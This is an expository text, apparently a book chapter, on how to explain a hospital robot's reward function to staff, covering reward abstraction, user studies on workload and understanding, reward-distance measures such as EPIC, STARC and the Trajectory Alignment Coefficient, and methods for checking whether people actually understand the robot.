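Bits and squared errors are useful to a designer only if they predict how people respond to an explanation. Sanneman and colleagues tested whether they do in two online experiments published in 2024. They expected understanding to fall as distortion rose, and workload to rise with complexity.

In the grid experiment, participants planned a path across a five-by-five grid whose squares had rewards between −1 and +1. One version had a continuous reward, which was highest at one square and fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. The other assigned rewards at random, so neighbouring squares could have very different values.

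The colour experiment used 122 colours. Participants planned a path that collected the most valuable samples. In the continuous version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. The discontinuous version divided the blue scale into eight bands with scrambled rewards, so two almost identical blues could be worth 0.5 and −0.5.

Participants saw the reward only as a heat map of between one and eight groups. Good abstractions become more complex as their distortion falls, so testing only those would have made it hard to separate the effects of complexity and distortion. The researchers therefore also built abstractions for the wrong objective. Some grouped grid squares by column or row, and others grouped colours by redness. One of the redness abstractions had two groups with average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, so a participant who learned its map perfectly would still know almost nothing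 about the reward.

Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 completed the colour experiment. The researchers excluded six from the first and two from the second for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, leaving 45 in each. Each person saw one continuous and one discontinuous reward. Ranking squares or colours by reward measured their feature understanding, and choosing a path measured their policy understanding. They also filled in the NASA TLX, a workload questionnaire. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises, on a scale from −1 to 1.

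| Reward | Distortion and feature understanding | Distortion and policy understanding | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, continuous | −0.97 (p < 0.001) | −0.63 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 (p < 0.001) | −0.68 (p < 0.001) | 0.53 (p < 0.001) |
| Colour, continuous | −0.47 (p < 0.001) | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colour, discontinuous | −0.40 (p < 0.001) | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

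The link between distortion and feature understanding is convincing because it appeared with all four rewards. The link between complexity and workload is weaker because it was significant for only one. Some people report high workload whatever they see, so the researchers also fitted a model to each experiment that combined its two rewards and accounted for these differences between people. In these models, each extra bit of complexity added 33.5 points of workload in the grid experiment (p < 0.001) and 39.4 in the colour experiment (p < 0.05).

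The colour experiment showed no clear effect on policy understanding, and Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, some participants found the best path by guessing, even when the abstraction gave them no information, which hid any benefit from a better abstraction. Second, the display was separate from the task. In the grid, the heat map covered the squares that people had to cross, but in the colour experiment they had to find each sample's colour on one chart, read its value from another and apply it to the path.

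This extra step may explain why the colour experiment was so much more demanding than the grid experiment. At zero bits, its fitted workload was 156 points, compared with 80 for the grid. The gap is about as large as the effect of two extra bits of detail, although the experiments had different participants and differed in other ways. The hospital might therefore help its staff more by colouring the corridors on the robot's map than by removing an entry from a separate table.

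Correlations with feature understanding were somewhat stronger for the continuous rewards, which Sanneman and colleagues take as a sign that such rewards may be easier to abstract. People can easily see a group of neighbouring squares as one region, whereas they have to learn scattered squares one by one.

### Unknown rewards and large robots

The method needs the true reward because the groups and their averages come from it. Designers who wrote the reward themselves already have it. If the robot is still learning the reward, designers can abstract the robot's current estimate, but the groups may change as that estimate changes.

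Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, partly relax this requirement by preparing several levels of detail before anyone has specified the final task. They trained a neural network to sort pictures of clothing into ten types by matching each picture to one of a set of learned prototypes, then gradually increased a penalty on using many prototypes. With a high penalty, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses all shared one prototype. The original training must still include whatever information the later task needs.

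Accuracy peaked at about 70% at an intermediate level of detail when the later task was to sort clothes into tops, shoes and other items, with one labelled example of each. With 50 examples of each, the level of detail mattered much less.

Peng and colleagues also asked 80 people to choose the best of four versions of a network for this three-way task. Of those who saw the prototypes, 55% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw only a plot of the network's error and 25% expected from guessing. People who saw prototypes from an older type of network did no better than chance. The experiment was about clothing rather than rewards, but it suggests that hospital staff should choose a level of detail by looking at example situations from each group rather than at a distortion score.

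*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) presents a method that automatically chooses how much detail to keep for an agent that learns from rewards. The method separates the error in the agent's estimates into a part caused by incomplete learning and a part caused by the abstraction. In four simulated tasks, it found abstractions that recovered the best possible performance with far fewer combinations of state and action. These abstractions are designed for the agent, and the paper leaves their use in explanations to future work. Separating the two errors could still help someone teaching a robot, because fine detail about a poorly learned reward is mostly noise.

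The other limit is that the exact solver Sanneman and colleagues used needs a table of every situation with its reward. This is manageable for 25 squares or 122 colours, but eight raw features with ten levels each would make 100 million situations. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) avoids the table by training a neural network that optimises a bound on complexity instead of its exact value. Peng and colleagues built on this network.

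If the reward is known, the designers may not need a neural network. With a fixed number of groups, the lowest distortion always comes from sorting situations by reward and cutting the list into bands, and a computer can do this quickly for a large sample of logged situations. Describing the bands is harder, because "everything worth between −5 and −3" doesn't help a nurse in a corridor. The designers can instead consider only groups that staff can describe with their own concepts, and accept somewhat higher distortion.

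### From a workload limit to a level of detail

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that designers start from the highest workload a person can accept, find the complexity this limit allows, and then minimise distortion at that complexity.

In the grid experiment, the fitted line was

workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

A limit of 130 points would allow (130 − 79.8) / 33.5 = 1.5 bits. This is enough to divide the four corridors into three groups, with the empty corridors together and each crowded one on its own. This grouping has a distortion of 0.005, compared with 0.01 for "empty or crowded". The improvement is hardly worth the extra half bit, so the designers should stay below the limit and use "empty or crowded".

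The hospital can't apply this fitted line to its own staff, so the designers need to collect their own data. In the colour experiment, the fitted workload was already 156 at zero bits, so a limit of 130 would have ruled out every explanation.

1. Build several abstractions of the robot's reward, with between two and eight groups.
2. Ask staff to use them to predict the robot's choices during ordinary work, and to fill in the NASA TLX after each one.
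3. Plot workload against complexity for each role, set a limit with the people who will read the explanations, and find the number of bits it allows.
4. Among the groupings within that limit that staff can put into words, choose the one with the lowest distortion. Merge any two groups if doing so barely raises the distortion.

Staff should help set the limit because, as Sanneman and colleagues warn, engineers may favour thorough explanations that are hard work for readers. Removing detail may also not always reduce the effort, since below some level an explanation could become so vague that it is harder to interpret.

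Rare situations need separate attention because distortion is an average. If the robot meets a child on the floor once in a thousand situations, and the abstraction gets the reward wrong by 9, the error adds only 9²/1000 = 0.081 to the distortion. The designers may want to give such a situation its own group even if this barely lowers the distortion.

### Working out what one person needs

A limit that suits most nurses may still be wrong for a particular nurse. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses a person's question to estimate how much she already knows. The robot plans with a detailed model of its task, and the method treats the person's understanding as the same model with some facts missing. The possible versions form a *lattice*, with the full model at the bottom and one more fact missing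 at each step up. If n facts could be missing, there are up to 2ⁿ versions.

Suppose a Mars rover returns to base to recharge before it collects a rock sample, and an operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Searching for an answer takes three steps.

1. Keep only the versions of the model in which the operator's plan would work, since she evidently believes it would.
2. Take the simplest of these versions.
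3. Find the cheapest set of facts that would make her plan fail in all of them.

Here it is enough to explain that the rover can collect a sample only if its battery is above 75%. An explanation that works for the simplest versions also works for the more detailed ones, so the robot doesn't have to find out exactly what the operator knows.

These explanations can be very short. In a set of rover problems with 12 removable kinds of fact and four rejected plans to explain, the smallest explanations used two kinds of fact on average and changed about 11 details of the person's model. Explaining everything would have changed 193. Finding the smallest explanation took 204 seconds on average. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the kind of fact that rules out the most plans relative to how much it adds to the explanation, took 49 seconds and produced explanations that were only slightly longer.

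Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real robot that was putting away groceries and needed help with a jar of sugar. A novice who asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself is told that it can't reach the shelf. An expert who suggests a particular grip is told that gripping the jar low would make the robot hit the table.

The hospital's designers could run a similar search over the four headings of their short form. In the quiet hour, the robot takes the main corridor, which scores +2.5, while the service corridor scores −0.5. A nurse who thinks only about risk to people expects the robot to take the service corridor. The table shows how her prediction changes as the robot tells her about other headings.

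| Headings she considers | Main corridor | Service corridor | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to people | 0 | +6.5 | Service corridor |
| Risk, rough handling | 0 | +3.5 | Service corridor |
| Risk, delay | +2.0 | +4.5 | Service corridor |
| Risk, wear | +0.5 | +4.5 | Service corridor |
| Risk, rough handling, wear | +0.5 | +1.5 | Service corridor |
| Risk, delay, wear | +2.5 | +2.5 | Either |
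| Risk, rough handling, delay | +2.0 | +1.5 | Main corridor |

The shortest sufficient answer is that the service corridor is both rougher and slower, since neither reason is enough alone. In the 2018 method, several of the rover's missing facts can together rule out a plan only if one of them does so alone, and the guarantee for the greedy search depends on this property. Reward penalties lack this property because they add up, so the guarantee does not apply to them. With only four headings, the designers can try every combination instead.

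Explanations of cost are likely to be longer for the same reason. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) extended the method to plans that would work but cost more. Explanations for these plans averaged between 4 and 6.6 facts, depending on the task, compared with fewer than 2.5 for plans that would not work.

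### Does less detail help?

In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues also tested simpler explanations on 28 students, who played a version of Sokoban without knowing its rules. After an invalid move, half of them saw the full model of the game, and the others saw a version with only the facts relevant to their mistakes so far. The group with the simpler version finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201, and reported a workload of 8.4, compared with 10.1. The largest difference was in mental demand. The researchers give no p-values, and with 14 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

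A larger study gives stronger evidence that people answer faster with a simplified explanation. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati recruited 180 people for *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* to read an explanation of a travel plan and answer questions about it. Among those who answered correctly, people with the fully simplified explanation took 238 seconds, and people with the original model took 394 (p < 0.001). Accuracy hardly differed. Of the people who finished in time and passed a check that they had read the instructions, 22 of 27 answered correctly with the simplified version and 18 of 21 with the original.

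Length alone did not determine how long people took to answer correctly. They needed 370 seconds with a 2,274-character explanation that included actions irrelevant to the question, but only 300 seconds with a 3,211-character explanation that left those actions out. Complexity in bits may also be a poor guide to effort, since an irrelevant group can have the same complexity as a useful one.

The original model also received the highest satisfaction rating, 90% compared with 85% for the simplified version. As in the Minecraft experiment, satisfaction ratings predicted speed poorly.

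People's own explanations suggest a reasonable starting length. In the 2026 study *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people why one plan was worse than another, or why a new restriction made a task impossible. They matched 151 of the 160 explanations to abstractions, meaning details of the problem, such as a bridge's weight limit, that can be removed to see whether the difference disappears. The coding was generous, because nearly any condition or duration a person mentioned could count. The number of details per explanation is more useful to a designer. Of the 151 explanations, 71 mentioned one detail, 43 mentioned two and 37 mentioned more.

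### Adding detail on request

The robot can also let people ask for more detail. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) proposes starting with a high-level answer and giving details if the person finds it insufficient, with different levels for bystanders, operators and programmers. The robot then doesn't have to guess how much detail each person wants, which is difficult to do. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) found that an outline of subgoals worked well for people who didn't need the details, but left open how a robot could identify those people.

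Explanations that readers can expand for more detail need nested groups, which the information bottleneck does not guarantee. Suppose six equally common situations have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The best two groups are 1–3 and 4–6, while the best three are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. A reader who asked for more detail would find that the situation with reward 3 was now grouped with the one with reward 4. Splitting one of the original groups instead, to give 1–3, 4–5 and 6, raises the distortion from 0.25 to 0.42 but lets the reader build on what she has already learned. The hospital's composite features are nested by design, since "rough handling" always expands into tray tilt and jerk.

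When a technician opens "rough handling", the robot should show the whole table again with the new rows included, rather than only the new rows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations of only how it differed from a policy the reader already knew. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. With "rough handling" open, the table has five rows, three fewer than the original.

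## Checking the abstracted reward against the robot's own

Whatever length of abstraction the hospital chooses, the designers should compare it with the robot's own reward before anyone relies on it. They can compare the two rewards' values or how they rank trajectories, or they can plan with the abstraction and measure how much of the robot's own reward the plan loses. All three tests measure *fidelity*, which is how closely the abstraction agrees with the original. The tests can give different results, and an abstraction whose values fit well may still lead a reader to expect the wrong route.

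### A close fit that predicts the wrong route

Suppose the designers merge closeness to people and speed near people into a plain average with a weight of −8. This gives each feature a weight of −4, whereas the robot's own reward gives closeness −5 and speed −3. Even if the two features are unrelated, the average explains 94% of the variance in this part of the reward, which most designers would call a good fit.

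Four routes to a ward differ only in these two features. The table gives their costs, which are rewards with the sign changed, so lower is better.

| Route | Closeness | Speed near people | Robot's cost | Abstracted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 13 | 12 |

The robot takes route B, but a reader who relies on the average expects route A. Under the robot's own reward function, A has a reward of −5 and B has a reward of −4.5, so choosing A has a *regret* of 0.5. Regret is the reward lost by following a chosen trajectory instead of the best one.

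The average makes route A look better than it is by 1 and route B look worse by 1.5. Together these errors shift the comparison by 2.5, five times the true gap between the routes. The same can happen whenever the robot has two nearly equal options, no matter how good the average fit is.

### What each test misses

The test of values, usually the mean squared error or distortion, gives 1.06 for the four routes, and the correlation between the two sets of costs is 0.96. Neither number shows that the two best routes have swapped places.

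Squared error also depends on the scale of the rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart in squared error even though they rank all policies the same way. A tiny reward and its negative have a very small squared error between them but rank policies in opposite order.

Comparing rankings does catch the reversal. Four routes make six pairs, and the two rewards order five of them the same way. But this test counts every pair equally. If the abstraction had swapped C and D instead of A and B, five pairs would still have matched, but nobody would have predicted the wrong route.

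Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, make a similar complaint about the learned rewards that developers use to train language models. They prove that some errors barely affect training, such as a wrong reward for an answer the model is very unlikely to give. Scores that weighted each wrong ranking by the harm it would do typically predicted the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak. Their analysis concerns training, but the hospital could similarly give more weight to mistakes among routes the robot is likely to consider.

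Regret counts only mistakes that change which route is chosen. To measure it, the designers use a planner to find the best route under the abstraction. They score that route with the robot's own reward and subtract that score from the score of the robot's best route. They can then divide the difference by the gap between the best and worst routes' scores, which is 8.5 here, to get a regret of about 6%.

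The abstraction can predict the wrong route even when the regret is small. Half a point is a small difference in reward, but a nurse pushing a bed along route B cares a great deal which corridor the robot takes. The designers should also record how often the abstraction correctly predicts the robot's route.

Zero regret isn't conclusive either, because it may hold only in the building where the designers measured it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

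The tests closest to behaviour are thus also the least demanding. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures from weak ones, which require only the best action to be correct, to strong ones, which require the whole structure of the reward to match. An abstraction with no error in any state would pass every test, but a useful short one is rarely that accurate, so the designers need the weaker tests to check whether its errors matter.

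Planning with the abstraction can also uncover problems that don't appear on ordinary routes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxy rewards that correlate with a true objective during typical behaviour. In its traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove normally. When a learning algorithm maximised average speed, the correlation broke down, and commutes were worse than under the normal driving policy.

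The hospital robot never optimises its abstracted reward, so it won't misbehave in this way. But a reader who uses that reward to predict what the robot will do next will look for the highest-scoring option, which may be an odd one. The two-concept reward for soup and visitors gave +1 for an empty corridor with no liquid on the tray, where the robot's own reward is 0. A planner using the two-concept reward would drive round an empty corridor forever, collecting a point on each stretch.

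### Differences that do not matter

Some differences between two rewards have no effect on the robot's choices, and a fair test should ignore them. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The number λ must be positive. Multiplying by it is *positive rescaling*, which leaves the trade-offs between features unchanged.

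The other two terms are *potential shaping*. The function Φ gives each state a score called its potential, and the robot earns the change in potential whenever it moves. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. Engineers often add shaping because frequent small bonuses help a robot learn.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each stretch of corridor it travels, and the engineers add 1 point for each stretch that brings it closer to the ward and subtract 1 for each that takes it further away. With no discounting, a stretch towards the ward scores 0 and a stretch away from it scores −2.

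| Route from the kitchen | Steps towards the ward | Steps away | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Detour | 11 | 1 | −12 | −2 |

The two rewards differ by 1 point on every step, but the direct route scores 2 points higher under both. The bonuses along a route add up to the difference in potential between its start and its end, so every route from the kitchen to the ward gains the same 10 points.

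Routes with different starting points gain different amounts from shaping. A delivery from a pharmacy three stretches away gains only 3 points, so shaping can change how it ranks against a delivery from the kitchen. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that shaping is guaranteed to preserve rankings only among trajectories with the same distribution of starting states. The designers should compare routes that share a starting point, or they may blame the abstraction for a difference caused by a harmless bonus.

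Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which route the robot prefers, because a delivery ends and the robot collects the constant more often on a longer route. This is why the +1 keeps the planner circling an empty corridor. Tests based on correlation ignore constants, so they would not detect the problem. The constant is harmless when a task goes on forever and later rewards are discounted.

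Skalse and colleagues add another harmless change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If a door sticks one time in ten, a penalty of 10 each time it sticks is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each attempt to open it. Once someone repairs the door, the two penalties are no longer equivalent.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

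Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so designers can look for the one that is easiest to read. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) automates this search. Its software starts with any reward it can evaluate, adds potential shaping, and adjusts the potential to minimise a proxy for how hard the result is to understand.

Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of cost. A sparsity cost penalises the size of the reward at each step, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. A smoothness cost penalises changes in the reward from one step to the next. For the corridor bonus above, the smoothness cost would recover the flat penalty of 1 point per stretch. They regard each cost as describing one way a reward can be readable, and suggest showing people the best result for each.

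In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 for a single goal square, Jenner and Gleave obscured the reward with several kinds of shaping, including a random one. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It was less successful with rewards that an algorithm had learned from examples in the grid. These stayed noisy, and one kind differed so much from the true reward that no shaping could make the two match. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the search made learned rewards significantly simpler but again left some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors in what the algorithm had learned.

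Their evidence is a set of plots of the rewards before and after the search, so it is still unclear how much the search helps readers. They also warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so two equivalent rewards may in practice produce robots that behave differently.

Unlike an abstraction, the search keeps the best behaviour exactly the same and does not necessarily reduce the number of features. It is best used first, because if the designers remove the progress bonus before they fit composites or concepts, they will not use a row of the short form on something that has no effect on the robot's choice of route.

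### Distances between rewards

A reward distance condenses the comparison into one number and ignores harmless differences. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes two steps. It first puts each reward into a standard form that cancels any shaping, by subtracting the average reward for leaving the current state and adding the discounted average for leaving the next one. It then calculates the correlation r between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to

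distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, opposite rewards 1, and uncorrelated rewards about 0.71.

When both rewards depend only on the state, as they do for the hospital robot, EPIC compares them by their ordinary correlation. If closeness and speed near people are unrelated, the plain average has a correlation of 0.97 with this part of the robot's reward, which gives a distance of 0.12. Although this distance looks reassuringly small, the same average led the reader to route A.

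Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the distance, multiplied by the size of the reward. K is at least 1, and it grows when the sample underrepresents steps that robots following the two rewards would take. Even if K is 1, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 makes the multiplier 160. A distance of 0.12 then allows a regret of almost 20 times the size of the reward, so the bound is too loose to help predict which corridor the robot will take.

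EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, such as a jump from the kitchen straight to the top floor. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may give meaningless values for such steps because they are unlike those in its training data. It proposes a distance called DARD that takes into account how the robot can move.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, also treats the sticking door's two penalties as equivalent. A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees high worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

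*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a STARC distance near 0 means two rewards order policies in almost the same way, while a distance near 1 means they order them in almost the opposite way. A middling distance doesn't show that the abstracted reward matches the robot's own, because almost all pairs of rewards have one.

Estimates from samples can also be much too high. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, on a scale where the exact opposite reward scored 1.7. The estimates still put the five rewards in the right order, so they are safer for choosing between abstractions than for certifying that one matches the robot's reward.

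A hospital's logs cover only a small part of what a robot could do. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but a robot that can only move to neighbouring squares can take fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, is designed for such sparse samples. In their tests, it recognised rewards from the same agent better than EPIC and DARD did. They also note that the STARC distances need estimates of long-term reward, which can take nearly as much computing as planning.

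The hospital's designers have both rewards and can simulate deliveries, so they can measure regret directly. A distance is more useful for quickly narrowing fifty candidate groupings to five before they run the planner.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues developed a score for ranking agreement called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between trajectories:

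coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the score, and neither does shaping if the trajectories in each pair start in the same state.

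In one example, a car's reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash scores 4 on average, more than staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked than take the gamble. The reward function ranks five of the six pairs of options as they do and reverses one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

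Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. The participants were given an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions for a small game in which an agent has to find food and water. With the reward functions alone, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also had the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. Their average workload on a seven-point scale was 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot.

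The set-up favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that later determined which agent was better. A real expert might rank inconsistently. Eight of the 11 people liked the version with the plot best, and some found the coefficient alone too aggregated to help much. The hospital's designers should look at which pairs of routes the abstraction reverses as well as at the total.

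A second study used a reward the same size as the hospital robot's. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the reward's eight weights for a simulated moon landing. Agents trained on rewards from the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). Those six also reported about 30% less workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

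Both studies tested whether the coefficient helps engineers choose a reward, and neither used it to check an explanation. But Muslimani and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that its formula can compare any two reward functions. The designers can therefore use the robot's own reward in place of the person's rankings, and the abstraction in place of the reward being tested. Nobody has to rank routes by hand, so they can use thousands of simulated ones.

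For the four routes in the table, the coefficient is again 0.67. If the speed value for route B is 1 instead of 1.5, the robot's costs are 5 for A and 3 for B, but the plain average gives both a cost of 4. The abstraction ties this pair and orders the other five as the robot does, so the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. It seems right that a tie should lower the coefficient less than a reversal, since readers know to ask when they can't separate two routes, but not when they have them in the wrong order.

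The result depends on the sample of routes as well as the formula. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, because a sample from one region can miss disagreements elsewhere. In the food-and-water game, scores from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient on a driving game with up to 400 preferences and found that it was a reliable guide to success only above a certain number of preferences. A hospital with many floors is probably more like the driving game, so it may need a larger sample.

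Designers could also choose the abstraction's weights to maximise ranking agreement instead of minimising squared error. Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 paper provides a smooth version of the coefficient for training a reward by gradually adjusting its weights. This version largely ignores pairs that the reward gets badly wrong, on the assumption that many of them are human mistakes. The robot's own ranking contains no such mistakes, so a bad disagreement is a real fault in the abstraction, and the designers would need to check for pairs that the method had largely ignored.

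### When correlations change after deployment

All these results depend on the situations in the sample, and those can change. In the old building, closeness to people and speed near them may rise together, because the robot passes people most closely in corridors where it has little room to slow down. In a new wing, it might pass people quickly at a safe distance in wide corridors and slowly at close range by the lifts. The robot's reward would stay the same, but the plain average would describe it less well.

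The table gives the share of the variance that a plain average leaves unexplained as the correlation falls, calculated from the variance formula for such averages.

| Correlation | Weights 5 and 3 | Weights 5 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 84% |
| 0 | 5.9% | 94% |

For "risk to people", the loss grows twentyfold but stays modest. For speed and motor noise, whose weights have opposite signs, the average was already poor and becomes nearly useless. The designers have to change the composite itself, because refitting its weight doesn't help. The best weight for the average is the same at every correlation, as long as the two features still vary by equal amounts.

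The danger is greater when a robot has learned its reward from examples, because the learned reward may be wrong as well as the explanation. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people crossing with dogs. The examples never include a dog alone, and at least four rules fit them equally well.

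| Rule the car may have learned | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for people | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Stop for people with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Stop for people or dogs | Stops | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Stop for any object | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The driver intended the car to stop for people or dogs. A designer who saw that people and dogs always appear together might merge them into one feature, "people and dogs", with a heavy penalty for not stopping. All four rules would then look the same to a passenger, who would reasonably assume that the car stops for a dog on its own. The abstraction would also score perfectly on every fidelity test that used the original examples.

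More examples from the same source don't solve the problem. In Mahmud and colleagues' simulations, rewards learned as weighted sums stopped improving after 128 trajectories because further trajectories contained nothing new. Their method instead reports how much each raw feature contributes to the reward in a familiar scene. If "dog" has a low weight when a person is walking two dogs, a tester can infer that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even without thinking of that scene beforehand. The tester then rejects the explanation and picks a better one, and the software updates the reward to match.

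In a simulated version of the dog case, this feedback reduced the average loss from 4.19 to 2.01 (the minimum possible was 2.00). The loss rose to 15.6 when the explanations showed how strongly each feature mattered but not in which direction. These results support checking the raw features, with their signs, before merging any of them, because a tester who sees only "people and dogs" can't spot a feature to reject.

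### Changing one feature at a time

The quickest way to find such problems is to raise one feature in a group while holding the others fixed, and compare how the two rewards change. The table does this for three plain averages.

| Feature raised by 1 | Composite | Change in robot's reward | Change in abstracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to people | Risk to people | −5 | −4 |
| Speed near people | Risk to people | −3 | −4 |
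| Route length | Delay | −2 | −1.5 |
| Stops | Delay | −1 | −1.5 |
| Speed | Activity | +5 | +1 |
| Motor noise | Activity | −3 | +1 |

The designers can accept or reject each difference in size, but they should reject a composite if a sign changes, as it does for motor noise. The results don't depend on how often the features occur together, so they remain valid when the robot moves to a new building.

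If the reward is not a weighted sum, the designers should repeat the test from several starting points. For example, adding a dog to a scene may change nothing if the car is already stopping for a person, but adding one to an empty road shows whether the car stops for dogs. Two features that are each either present or absent give only four scenes to try. For larger groups, the designers can test each feature alone and each pair.

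Single changes don't show how the errors combine on a whole route, so the designers should also repeat the fidelity tests on altered data:

1. **Break the correlation.** Shuffle one feature's values among the logged states, which reduces its correlation with the others to about zero but keeps its usual range. Discard impossible combinations, such as a high speed near people in an empty corridor, then measure the error again.
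2. **Close the best route.** Remove the robot's preferred corridor from the simulation and see whether the abstraction still predicts its next choice. This finds rankings that are right only at the top.
3. **Simulate the new building.** Plan with both rewards on its floor plan, and record the regret and the share of routes on which they agree.

After deployment, the designers can track the correlations between the features in each composite. If they will accept at most 5% unexplained variance in "risk to people", the correlation between closeness and speed near people can fall to about 0.09, according to the formula. If it falls further, they should go back to the exact formula or give each feature its own row.

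## Testing whether people understand the robot better

An abstraction can match the robot's reward on every route in the building and still leave a nurse unsure which corridor to keep clear. Fidelity tests don't detect this because they compare rewards without involving people. To find out what people learn from an explanation, the hospital has to ask them questions with known answers and measure how much effort answering takes.

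### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

People can like an explanation that teaches them nothing, although asking whether they like it is much easier than testing what they learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group of 63 also read an explanation based on the rules behind the answer, another read an explanation with no new information, and the third read nothing more. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

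People who read the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who read the empty ones (p = 0.0025), and people who read the empty ones did no better than those who read none (p = 0.47). Yet people rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. The advantage of useful explanations over none is less certain, since it was significant for the bonuses people earned (p = 0.036) but not for their average error (p = 0.07).

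Asking people to rate their own understanding has a similar weakness. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's ratings fell after they took a test. Gyevnar and Towers add in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that ratings may depend on how a question is worded and who answers it.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because staff won't read an explanation they hate. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) recorded response time, accuracy and satisfaction separately. It asked for the satisfaction rating before telling people whether their answer was correct, so that this feedback could not affect the rating.

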